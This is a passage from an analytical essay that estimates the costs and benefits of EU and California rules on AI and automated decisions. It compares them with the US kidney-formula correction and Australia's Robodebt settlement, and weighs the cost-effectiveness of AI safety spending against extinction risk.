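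The total excludes human oversight because users pay for it. The Commission's figures imply 19,000 to 57,000 high-risk systems. Many systems have more than one user, but if each had only one, who spent €5,000 to €8,000 a year on oversight, the annual cost would be roughly €100 million to €460 million, about the same as suppliers' one-time cost.

Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, noted that the Commission had left out some categories of cost that its own supporting study included. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the supporting study, called this factually incorrect. The think tank had apparently applied an upper bound to every AI system, high-risk or not, and counted work that companies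 would do anyway.

California's assessment used the same formula with rougher inputs. The rules would require businesses to tell people when software makes important decisions about them, let them opt out in many cases, and explain the decision on request. Behnke and colleagues assumed each business would spend four to six hours per working day on compliance for about a quarter of a year. At a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, that costs $21,900 to $32,800. They based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts told them about other parts of the package.

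They also did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law use such software, so they calculated the cost for a quarter, half and all of them, and averaged the three results. This gave $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year.

CMC (2024), a consultancy whose comments the state's chamber of commerce published, said the assessment substantially understated the costs. The assessment counted only wages and payments to contractors, so it left out, for instance, any losses to a lender when good customers opt out and it has to assess them by a slower method.

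### How California's rule became cheaper

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency's board proposed a narrower draft. National Law Review (2025) reported that the agency expected the changes to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the whole package's cost. According to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the package's ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the $4.8 billion, and the rules on automated decisions for 9%, or $448 million.

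The earlier draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide. The new one covers only software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rule doesn't apply to an employer if a manager understands the software's score, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. The agency also dropped decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, and kept those about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. It now estimates, based on its "knowledge and expertise", that 10% of covered businesses will have to comply, or 5,233 businesses.

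The fall in the number of businesses explains nearly all of the saving. The new estimate is about $86,000 per business over ten years, compared with $64,000 to $101,000 under the original assumptions, so the cost per business has hardly changed.

The agency also deleted the parts of the rule closest to a fairness audit, to make the rule simpler to implement. The earlier draft would have required businesses to test that systems identifying or profiling people by physical features, such as their faces, worked and did not discriminate. It would also have required them to notify people after an unfavourable decision. Because the agency had never estimated the monetary value of the benefits, its assessment counts the savings from these deletions but not the lost protection, a method that makes any narrower rule look better.

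Keeping a person in charge also does not guarantee fair results, as Kentucky's bail decisions showed.

*Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* (Bass, Berry & Sims, 2025) reports that the state announced final approval on 23 September 2025. The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, so nobody can yet compare the estimate with what companies spend.

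The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 with duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. These duties were not in the 2021 proposal, and the Commission's cost figures do not cover them.

### Benefits with a price and without one

The Commission described how the AI Act would make products safer and reduce discrimination, but it did not estimate how many injuries or unfair decisions the law would prevent. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the Commission's supporting study calculated only compliance costs. The Commission's assessment does give a monetary value for one benefit, citing a study suggesting that a common European framework, instead of separate national ones, could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. That figure reflects the gain from uniform rules and does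 not measure how many people the rules protect.

The Commission accepted that rights could outweigh money. Its example was recruitment software that would be profitable only if its supplier did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. It wrote that in such a case the law implicitly puts the right not to suffer discrimination above the lost business. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a positive *Opinion* on the draft assessment at the second review.

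The Commission also argued that actual costs would be lower than its estimate, because suppliers of high-risk systems would take extra care anyway to avoid bad publicity. If so, the law's benefits would be lower too. If a company would have checked its data for bias without the AI Act, neither the cost nor the benefit of that check should be attributed to the law.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that the state's package of rules will bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, against $4.8 billion in costs, a return of nearly $60 for every dollar. All of those benefits come from cybercrime that the security audits and risk assessments are supposed to prevent. Behnke and colleagues had found no data for pricing the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so the official estimate for those rules includes $448 million in costs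 and no benefits in dollars. The agency nonetheless considers the package's unpriced benefits much more significant than its unpriced costs.

Even the priced benefit is weak. Behnke and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

1. They took the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven kinds of cybercrime between 2016 and 2023.
2. They projected those losses forward, to $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105 billion in 2036.
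3. They multiplied by five, because the FBI had found that only about a fifth of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime.
4. They assumed the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses. In an IBM survey, data breaches cost firms that were badly out of line with security laws about that much more than the average firm.

The results were $1.5 billion for 2027 and $66 billion for 2036. The second figure implies that seven kinds of cybercrime would otherwise cost California $526 billion in 2036, about an eighth of the state's current annual economic output.

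The growth rate is the main problem. The economists divided the total percentage increase by the number of years, then seem to have compounded the result. If losses had grown eightfold in seven years, this method would give (8 − 1) ÷ 7, or 100% a year, but the true compound rate is 35%. Over nine more years, 100% growth multiplies losses by 512, and 35% growth multiplies them by about 14. The economists' projected losses grow 44-fold between 2027 and 2036. If they had added the same amount each year instead of compounding, losses could have grown only about threefold.

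When the agency weakened and delayed the security audits, its estimate of the benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. It had moved the ten-year period from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which dropped the year with the smallest benefit and added one worth $111 billion. Its comparison with other options has a similar fault. The agency seems to have updated the figures for its own rule but left the alternatives at their earlier values. It lists the less strict alternative at a cost of $7.8 billion, more than the rule itself, and the stricter one at only $186 billion of benefits.

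### Break-even analysis

When regulators cannot price a benefit, they can turn the calculation round and ask how much benefit would justify the cost. This is break-even analysis:

harms to prevent per year = yearly cost ÷ value of preventing one harm

California's rules on automated decisions cost $448 million over ten years, or about $45 million a year. Suppose preventing one unfair refusal of a promotion is worth $5,000. The rules must then prevent about 9,000 refusals a year to cover their cost. This total can be compared with the number of people exposed.

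The best available count of people exposed comes from Encina Advisors (2025), in an analysis of a different California bill, on automated decisions at work, which the state's chamber of commerce circulated. It estimated that 3.4 million employees a year face a decision about promotion. If software alone decides for 10% of them, borrowing the agency's percentage of businesses, about 340,000 people are exposed. These are the results for three values:

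| Value of preventing one unfair refusal | Refusals to prevent each year | Per business each year | Share of the 340,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 45,000 | 8.6 | 13% |
| $5,000 | 9,000 | 1.7 | 2.6% |
| $20,000 | 2,200 | 0.4 | 0.7% |

The third column is the most reliable because it does not depend on the agency's guess about how many businesses are covered. If the true number were twice as high, the total cost and the number of refusals to prevent would both double. At $5,000 per refusal, a business has to prevent fewer than two unfair refusals a year, which seems few for a company that makes hundreds of decisions. But the low value may be nearer the truth for promotions, because a promotion that goes to one worker often does not go to another, so society gains less than the worker does.

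Suppose that 10% of the 340,000 decisions about workers are wrong, that 5% of the workers affected by those errors ask for a human review (the appeal rate Encina Advisors assumed), and that half of those requests succeed. Then 850 people a year would get a better decision, about a tenth of the 9,000 needed. The rest would have to come from lending, housing, education, hiring and health care, or from businesses improving their software before anyone complained. After January, the agency could partly check this estimate by asking a sample of businesses how many requests they receive and how many decisions they change.

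Appeals would also raise the cost. Encina Advisors expected 5% of workers to appeal decisions about promotions and bonuses and 2% to request their data, at a total cost of $524 million to $1.05 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 to $2,100 per request. If 5% of the 340,000 appealed, employers would pay another $18 million to $35 million, and the break-even number would rise from 9,000 to between 12,500 and 16,000. Encina's estimate comes from the side that opposed the bill, so the true cost may be lower.

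Enforcement also matters, because businesses may ignore the rules if they don't expect inspections. The agency expects the whole package to add only $129,035 a year to its own costs, for handling complaints and filings.

The same calculation is easier with European figures. The supplier of a recruitment system pays €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements, and five years of human oversight costs the system's user another €25,000 to €40,000. At €5,000 per wrongful rejection, the requirements pay for themselves if they prevent six to nine rejections in five years. A system that screens thousands of applicants could easily make that many mistakes, but the benefit still depends on whether the person overseeing the software notices them.

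The break-even test is much less useful for rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. At $10 million per life, the value Jones used, a safety law that also cost $45 million a year would have to save about 4.5 American lives a year in expectation. Since an extinction would kill all 340 million Americans, the law would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of one by 1.3 in 100 million. Supporters of almost any safety law could claim that it does this, and a regulator has no way to check, whereas for promotions it can at least count the appeals.

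## Two harms that can be counted: US kidney waiting lists and Australian welfare debts

Some automated decisions leave good enough records to count the people they harmed and what those people later got back. Two examples are a formula that delayed Black Americans' access to kidney transplants and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it. The kidney formula is simple arithmetic that laboratories apply to blood test results, and Robodebt applied a fixed rule to income records, so neither used machine learning. People campaigned or sued over both and won a remedy, so an analyst can try to divide the value of the remedy by the cost of the campaign or lawsuit. The two estimates here are original illustrations, not published findings, and several inputs are invented.

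### How the formula delayed transplants

Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) to judge how well a patient's kidneys clean the blood. The formula calculates a score from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A healthy adult under 60 scores above 90. Until 2021, laboratories also multiplied the score if the patient was Black, by 1.159 in one common version and 1.210 in another, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. The formula used race explicitly, unlike the health algorithm that learned its bias from cost data.

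*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) explains why the multiplier mattered. An American adult on the transplant list starts to earn waiting time when their score falls to 20 or when they begin regular dialysis, and people who start earlier generally get a kidney sooner. A Black patient not on regular dialysis who would have scored 19 without the multiplier scored 22 with it, and so earned no waiting time. Even under the smaller multiplier, such a patient's unadjusted score had to fall to about 17 before they started to earn it.

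Experts disagree about whether the multiplier was a mistake. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The usual estimates matched the patients' measured kidney function poorly, and patients reached the threshold of 20 sooner when the multiplier was removed. A dissenting paper, *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that Black patients and others with the same score under the old formula had nearly the same measured function, and that this is no longer true under the new one. If that is right, removing the multiplier moved kidneys between patients without correcting an injustice. The estimate below assumes that the dissenting paper is wrong, as the main American kidney organisations did when they recommended a formula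 without race in 2021.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based formulas from its system in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required every kidney programme to identify Black candidates whom those formulas had delayed and request backdated waiting time for them.

### Who gained from the correction

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with a total of 51,061 extra years of waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years each (study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, reported in HealthDay, 2026). That is a large advantage when the average wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

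The number of additional transplants this produced is harder to estimate. Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counted 2,867 candidates with corrected waiting times who received a kidney, but many of them would have received one anyway. Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy and found that it was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. News accounts don't give the period that rate covers. With about 27,000 Black registrations on the list at any time, it means roughly 140 extra transplants a year if the rate is yearly and 1,700 if it is monthly.

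National counts give a figure between the two. The *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.39% to 30.19%. At the old share, they would have received about 980 fewer of the 54,621 transplants in the second period, a gain of about 490 a year. Some of this gain may have other causes, such as a change in who joined the waiting list.

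In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, a charity, said that the gains had since flattened because the policy made up for past harm. In Khazanchi's data, the transplant rate among Black candidates fell after the initial jump, by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. It fell just as fast among other candidates, so the decline does not show that Black patients fell behind again.

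Garimella also stressed that the increase had not reduced transplants for other groups. Those transplants rose from 35,303 to 38,133, but only because the total grew by 11%. If the shares had stayed the same, other groups would have received about 980 more. When kidneys are scarce, moving one patient up the list moves another down, so much of the benefit is fairer distribution rather than extra years of life.

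The death rates fit this reading. Deaths among Black candidates on the list fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years, but Li found that they also fell in every other group. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for differences between candidates and found that transplants from deceased donors became more frequent for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. The trend in deaths was the same for both groups.

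### A price for a fairer list

Published figures cover only a small part of the cost. The network's contractor expected to spend 865 hours on backdating, which comes to about $79,000 at $91 an hour, the software developer's wage in California's assessment of its privacy rules. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) estimates that a follow-up rule on written procedures and notices to patients would cost the network another $124,192. Hospitals did most of the work, and the network never estimated its cost. It described the follow-up rule's effect on hospital budgets as "medium-high".

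If hospitals spent two hours, at $50 an hour, on each of the 56,344 Black candidates in Khazanchi's study, the work would have cost $5.6 million. Another $4 million for the research, meetings and campaigning that led to the change, a figure that is a pure guess, would bring the total to about $10 million.

Dividing $10 million by 51,061 years gives about $200 per year of waiting time restored. This figure is misleading because a year of waiting time only gives a patient a stronger claim on a kidney that someone else also needs.

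A better estimate counts years of healthy life. Suppose a transplant gives the recipient five more healthy years than staying on the list would. The 490 transplants a year would give Black patients 2,450 healthy years and take about as many from other patients. If every year counts equally, the net gain is zero and the work isn't worth funding at any budget. A funder who cares about repairing the injustice could instead value a year restored to a patient the formula had held back at 20% more than a year another patient loses, or at twice as much. The net gain would then be worth 490 or 2,450 healthy years, respectively, for each year the work brought the remedy forward.

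It is also unknown how much sooner the remedy came. American organisations began to reconsider the multiplier in 2019, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, and a task force spent ten months on it. By March 2022, before the network's ban, 30% of clinical laboratories had adopted the new formula. By late October it accounted for 70% of recent reports in a database covering 167 million patients. The ban may therefore have advanced the change by only a few months.

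Nothing suggests, however, that hospitals would have done the backdating unprompted. The network's committees first proposed to make it voluntary, expecting hospitals to resist the extra work. They made it compulsory after public commenters overwhelmingly asked for that.

| Remedy came sooner by | Years count equally | Restored year worth 20% more | Restored year worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
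| 3 months | No gain | $82,000 per DALY | $16,000 per DALY |
| 1 year | No gain | $20,000 per DALY | $4,100 per DALY |
| 5 years | No gain | $4,100 per DALY | $820 per DALY |

Every figure in the last two columns is better than the American medical standard of $100,000, but none is within a factor of ten of the figure for bednets. The whole range depends on a moral weight and a guess about history, so a better count of transplants would narrow it only a little.

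The correction missed many eligible patients. At one transplant centre, 274 Black patients were eligible for restored waiting time, but only 109 received it, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove their case, and nine had died. A donor with new money might do more good by paying someone to find old blood tests, if they still exist, than by funding another campaign. Some of the network's committee members had doubted that hospitals could find such records for patients already on dialysis.

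### What Robodebt's victims recovered

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and calculated debts by averaging people's income over time. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Some went without food or fell into extreme debt, and some died by suicide.

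In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, in addition to an earlier settlement of A$112 million. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and the government will pay up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. Lawyers reopened the matter after a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, uncovered new information. The government planned to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests so that claimants would not lose part of it through lower benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

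Dividing A$475 million by A$13.5 million gives A$35 for claimants per dollar of legal work. The true cost may be much higher, because another A$60 million of the settlement is neither compensation nor legal costs. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the case has gone to an appeals court over its payout. If the whole A$60 million counts as a cost of winning the case, the return falls to A$6.50 per dollar.

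The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Dividing that by A$13.5 million gives a higher figure, about A$180 per dollar, but this estimate is worse because it credits the lawyers in one case with every loss the government suffered over Robodebt while counting only that case's costs.

The same two assumptions matter here as for kidneys. Without the case, the government might have paid nothing, or paid the same sum later under pressure from the royal commission. At 5% interest, receiving A$475 million one year early is worth about A$23 million to the claimants, and five years early is worth about A$103 million.

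The money also comes from taxpayers. Someone who thinks the government owed it to claimants can count all of it as a gain, because nobody has a right to keep what they owe, but a calculation based only on well-being has to subtract the taxpayers' loss. If a dollar does 1.5 times as much good for a claimant as for a taxpayer, each dollar transferred produces a net gain worth 50 cents to a taxpayer.

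| Without the case, the government would have paid | Return per A$1 of legal costs, whole payment counted | Return per A$1, taxpayers' loss subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| The same sum a year later | A$1.70 | A$0.80 |
| The same sum five years later | A$7.60 | A$3.80 |
| Nothing | A$35 | A$18 |

Using A$73.5 million as the cost instead of A$13.5 million divides every figure by 5.4. In the first row, the case would then cost several times the value of what it achieved.

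Stopping schemes like this one sooner may be a larger benefit of legal work than compensation. "Hundreds of thousands" of false accusations over about four years means at least 50,000 a year. If A$3,800 is a fair value for the harm to each person, ending the scheme a year earlier would have been worth at least A$190 million, and people would not have had to wait until 2026 to benefit. The claimants may have suffered more than the average victim, so A$3,800 could be too high for the rest, though it is far too low for the families of those who died.

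A donor choosing between causes would still want to compare the result with GiveWell's cash benchmark. Suppose a Robodebt claimant lives on A$30,000 a year, a cash recipient lives on A$1,000, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. An extra dollar is then worth 30 times as much to the cash recipient. On these assumptions, even the best case in the table, A$35 per dollar, is worth about 1.2 times the benchmark, compared with 16 times for the bednet grant in Ituri.

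That comparison assumes the legal costs are never recovered. When a case succeeds, the defendant may repay them, and a donor who advanced the money can use it for another case. Such a donor's cost is the money lost on failed cases, which neither estimate includes.

### Counting only the winners

This section covers these two cases because they succeeded. Lawsuits dismissed in their first month rarely make the news, so a search for well-documented remedies will miss failed attempts. Robodebt is extreme even among successes, since its settlement is the largest from any class action in Australian history.

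In a hypothetical portfolio, a funder backs 20 cases, one of which is Robodebt at its real size. The other 19 cost A$5 million each. Four of those recover A$20 million each and 15 recover nothing.

| Cases counted | Legal costs | Money recovered | Return per A$1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt alone | A$13.5 million | A$475 million | A$35 |
| The five winners | A$33.5 million | A$555 million | A$17 |
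| All 20 | A$108.5 million | A$555 million | A$5.10 |
| All except Robodebt | A$95 million | A$80 million | A$0.80 |

The portfolio as a whole does well only because of one case. If each case has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming another Robodebt, a funder who backs 20 cases has a 36% chance that none of them will. The model of AI safety in which a tenth of researchers produce 90% of the impact has the same pattern, but with lawsuits, funders can eventually see which cases produced the impact.

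The kidney estimate has the same weakness, because its $10 million covers only the one campaign that changed a formula. If people also spent $10 million on each of four other campaigns that changed nothing, the total is $50 million. The middle estimate, which assumes that the remedy came a year sooner and that a restored year is worth 20% more, then rises from $20,000 to $102,000 per DALY, just above the American medical standard.

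An evaluator also needs a full list of cases, not just the successes, to estimate the effects of losing. A court that rejects a claim may set a precedent that protects other agencies using the same method. A loss can also do some good, for instance when a government abandons a scheme to avoid a second lawsuit.

Evaluators can get them by choosing cases before anyone knows how they end. One candidate is a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that has run the transplant network under a government contract. The plaintiffs claim that it lengthened Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that the nonprofit has asked the court to dismiss it from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the scores. An evaluator could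 record the expected cost and the chance of success now, and keep the case in the average whatever the court decides. Foundations could do this more easily than outsiders because they have a list of every grant they made, including those that achieved nothing.

Evaluators would have to follow the cases for a long time. An evaluator who stopped following Robodebt after the 2021 settlement would have credited the lawyers with A$112 million, less than a fifth of the two settlements' current total.

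## How far the answers depend on tractability

Estimates for AI safety work depend on an assumption about tractability because the work has no record of results that an evaluator can count. The kidney campaign and the Robodebt case have such records, even if people disagree about who deserves the credit. The effect of the tractability assumption is easiest to see when every estimate is in dollars per basis point of existential risk reduced.

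### One scale

Most published estimates are close together. Impact List's estimate is $120 million per basis point, and Denkenberger's median is $250 million. The defaults of Rethink Priorities' 2023 calculator imply $130 million to $330 million on one reading. The doubling rule gives $270 million if the risk is 1%, people have spent $2 billion so far and each doubling removes 5% of the risk.

Jones's baseline implies a price thousands of times higher. For a country that spends 1% of GDP a year, the steps are:

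1. One percent of American GDP is $310 billion a year, or $3.1 trillion over ten years. That is a tenth of one year's GDP.
2. In the model, a full year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk. A tenth of a year's GDP therefore eliminates 1 − 0.5^0.1, or 6.7%.
3. Half of the 1% risk is removable, which is 50 basis points. Eliminating 6.7% of that lowers the risk by about 3.4 basis points.
4. Dividing $3.1 trillion by 3.4 gives about $0.9 trillion per basis point.

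Denkenberger's median price is for roughly the three-billionth dollar spent, while Jones's price is an average over $3.1 trillion. The price normally rises as people spend more, so some of the gap between the two does not reflect disagreement.

### Two thresholds

Lowering extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. GiveWell's grant in Ituri saves a life for $3,700, so saving 800,000 lives at that rate would cost about $3 billion. AI safety work is more cost-effective than the grant if it lowers the risk by a basis point for less than that. The limit is about $8 billion when compared with GiveWell's weakest acceptable grants, which save a life for roughly $9,900.

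A government's threshold is much more lenient. Reducing the risk by one basis point saves 34,000 of the 340 million Americans in expectation, which is worth $340 billion at $10 million per life. The two thresholds differ by more than a factor of 100, so many estimates fall between them.

| Estimate | Spending it refers to | Price per basis point | Beats GiveWell (under $3 billion)? | Passes the US test (under $340 billion)? |
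|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact List | Average and next dollar not separated | $120 million | Yes, 25 times over | Yes |
| Denkenberger's median | The three-billionth dollar | $250 million | Yes, 12 times over | Yes |
| Doubling rule, 5% per doubling | $2 billion so far | $270 million | Yes, 11 times over | Yes |
| Doubling rule, 0.5% per doubling | $2 billion so far | $2.8 billion | Barely | Yes |
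| Shulman and Thornley's programme | $400 billion | $40 billion | No | Yes |
| Jones's baseline | $3.1 trillion | $0.9 trillion | No | No |

Shulman and Thornley's price covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and is calculated as if any catastrophe that kills 5 billion people were extinction. Jones's baseline returns about 40 cents of benefit per dollar, in line with the corrected version of the model. If the initial risk is 5% instead of 1%, the price falls to about $185 billion and the spending passes a cost-benefit test.

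The calculation also works in reverse, as a break-even analysis. Instead of assuming that a doubling removes 5% of the risk, a funder can ask how much it would have to remove:

| Current risk | Total spending | Cut per doubling needed to beat GiveWell | Cut per doubling needed to pass the US test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | 0.46% | 0.004% |
| 1% | $20 billion | 4.5% | 0.04% |
| 10% | $20 billion | 0.46% | 0.004% |
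| 0.38% (the superforecasters' figure) | $20 billion | 11.5% | 0.11% |

Almost anyone who thinks safety work helps at all should accept the last column. The GiveWell column is harder to accept, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects the field to spend $20 billion must believe that doubling that spending would remove 4.5% of the risk. That is close to the 5% that the student's calculator took from a forum comment.

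### Falling returns

If the risk is 1% and each doubling of total spending cuts it by 5%, the price on the doubling curve passes $3 billion when total spending reaches about $19 billion, and $340 billion at about $1.5 trillion. If annual spending started at $1 billion in 2026 and tripled every year, the total would pass $19 billion in 2029.

Jones's price per basis point is high partly because of the larger budget and partly because of Jones's own curve and inputs. If a country spent $3.1 trillion along the doubling curve, it would remove about 42 basis points at an average of $74 billion each. That is about 270 times the price per basis point of the next dollar spent at $2 billion, entirely because the budget is larger. Jones's curve and inputs account for the remaining factor of about 12. Jones's curve is almost straight at the start, so the first billion dollars removes about as many basis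 points as the hundredth. As a result, the two models' estimates for a donor giving today still differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

Michael Dickens's 2026 model is instead based on a guess at the cost of solving the whole alignment problem. Dickens put the cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it is above $32 billion. In the model, the problem is solved if total investment exceeds the cost. Using Dickens's guess about future investment, the model gives a 12% chance of this, although Dickens would have said perhaps 20%.

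The model was built for a narrower comparison, between general alignment work and work to make AI care about animals. Dickens guessed that the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve and that early money there attracts 1 to 10 times its amount in further funding. Work on it is wasted if alignment fails, or if an aligned AI would treat animals well anyway, which Dickens thought 70% likely. In the model, the animal work was 1.7 times as cost-effective at making progress on its own problem, with a 90% range from 0.22 to 5.1. Counting only animal welfare, it did 2.7 times as much good. When Dickens removed the assumption that early money attracts more, the ranking reversed, and general alignment work came out 1.5 times better for animals.

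The cost range also gives a rough price for each basis point of extinction risk reduced. If every doubling within each half of the range is equally likely to contain the true cost, each doubling of total spending below $32 billion adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling above it adds 15 points. At a total of $5 billion, one more dollar adds about 1.4 in 100 billion to that chance. If failure to solve alignment meant certain extinction, reducing the risk by a basis point would cost about $7 million. It would cost $70 million if failure meant a 10% chance of extinction, and $700 million if it meant a 1% chance.

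Even the last of these beats GiveWell. Returns per doubling rise with spending in this model because Dickens thinks the problem is probably expensive to solve. The usual assumption is that returns fall because funders find the cheapest gains first. Some effective altruists also doubt that a young field with no agreed methods has many cheap gains.

### All-or-nothing success

In Dickens's model, money achieves nothing unless the total reaches the cost of a solution. Small donations can still be worthwhile, because a donor who has no idea where that threshold lies has a small chance of supplying the dollar that crosses it. Averaging over all possible thresholds gives smooth returns like those of the doubling rule.

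The result depends on how confident someone is about the threshold. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that the first $5 billion was enough, a 40% chance that a trillion would not be, and a 10% chance that the answer lies between. That 10% is spread over nearly eight doublings of spending, so each doubling adds 1.3 percentage points instead of 5, and a basis point costs about four times as much. Rethink Priorities' developers had something like this in mind when they called themselves bearish on what money alone can do. Someone certain that the threshold lies outside this range would have no reason to give.

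### Backfire

If a project helps with probability 1 − q and does equal harm with probability q, its expected value is 1 − 2q times what it would be if the project always helped. A 30% chance of harm raises Denkenberger's $250 million to $625 million, and a 45% chance raises it to $2.5 billion.

If backfire would do as much harm as success would do good, the estimate falls below the GiveWell benchmark when the chance of backfire rather than success is about 46%. At 50%, the work has no expected value. Backfire therefore changes the result of the comparison with bednets only when it is nearly as likely as success. If the harm is twice as large as the good, the estimate falls below the benchmark at about 31%.

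Those chances are plausible. Someone who thinks the AI safety community sped up the race by helping to start leading companies, as Sempere worried, could reasonably put q above 50% for its past work. A donor who is unsure about q, and thinks 30% and 60% are equally likely, should still use the average of 45%, which makes the estimated cost ten times as high.

### The size of the future

Many people in the field think both thresholds are too low because they leave out future generations. If future generations are included, even a tiny effect on the risk seems to justify any price. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*, using the same expected-value reasoning as the people he criticises.

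Thorstad starts with a model from Toby Ord in which each century of human existence has value v and humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. That equals four centuries' worth of value if r is 20% and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v.

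In this model the risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%, and no cut in this century's risk can be worth more than one century of human life. If the cut is a fixed number of basis points instead of a fixed fraction, its value is inversely proportional to the level of risk, so people who think the risk is higher should value each basis point less.

Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but the increase is small for people who think the risk is high. If each century's value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5 centuries, while the same cut in a 0.2% risk is worth almost 50,000.

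What rescues the usual view is the "time of perils" that Rethink Priorities also assumes. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different risks afterwards. His results convert to a price limit if a century with 8 billion people alive counts as about 11 billion lives. The table shows the highest price per basis point at which safety work still beats bednets at $3,700 a life:

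| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $320 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.1% | $3.2 trillion | $570 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.01% | $32 trillion | $5.4 trillion | $20 billion |

The last column shows the limit if Thorstad is right that the danger won't end soon. It is still about seven times the $3 billion limit for people alive today, because even a short future includes people not yet born. All the estimates around $250 million are well below it. If Thorstad is right, the ordinary case for AI safety work therefore still holds, but the work no longer beats everything else by many orders of magnitude, as it does in Rethink Priorities' risk-neutral scores.

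The main question is whether the danger will end soon. Thorstad finds the hope that humanity will become wiser short on detail. For instance, several countries already contain 5% of the world's population, so greater international unity would make their governments care about at most twenty times as many people, and the argument needs a far larger change. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also create danger. For example, methods for deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards the Earth.

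The argument that matters most here is that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote, saying only that it raises too many questions for one paper. Someone who thinks a well-aligned AI would make humanity permanently safe therefore still has a reason to believe in a short time of perils, and that reason favours AI safety over work on other risks.

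*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the conclusion requires near-certainty that a very large future won't happen. A 1% chance of the case in the table's bottom left corner, where the cut is worth 160 centuries, adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value, which is 16 times what the cut is worth if the danger never ends. The arithmetic is correct, but the whole result then depends on a 1% credence that nobody can check.

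According to a summary of a second paper by Thorstad, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, the usual models often treat a cut in the total risk over all time as a cut in this century's risk. For humanity to have even a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk per century would have to be about one in a million. The models also ignore other causes of extinction, which would remain after the AI risk fell, and assume that the population will fill every available place, even though it may shrink.

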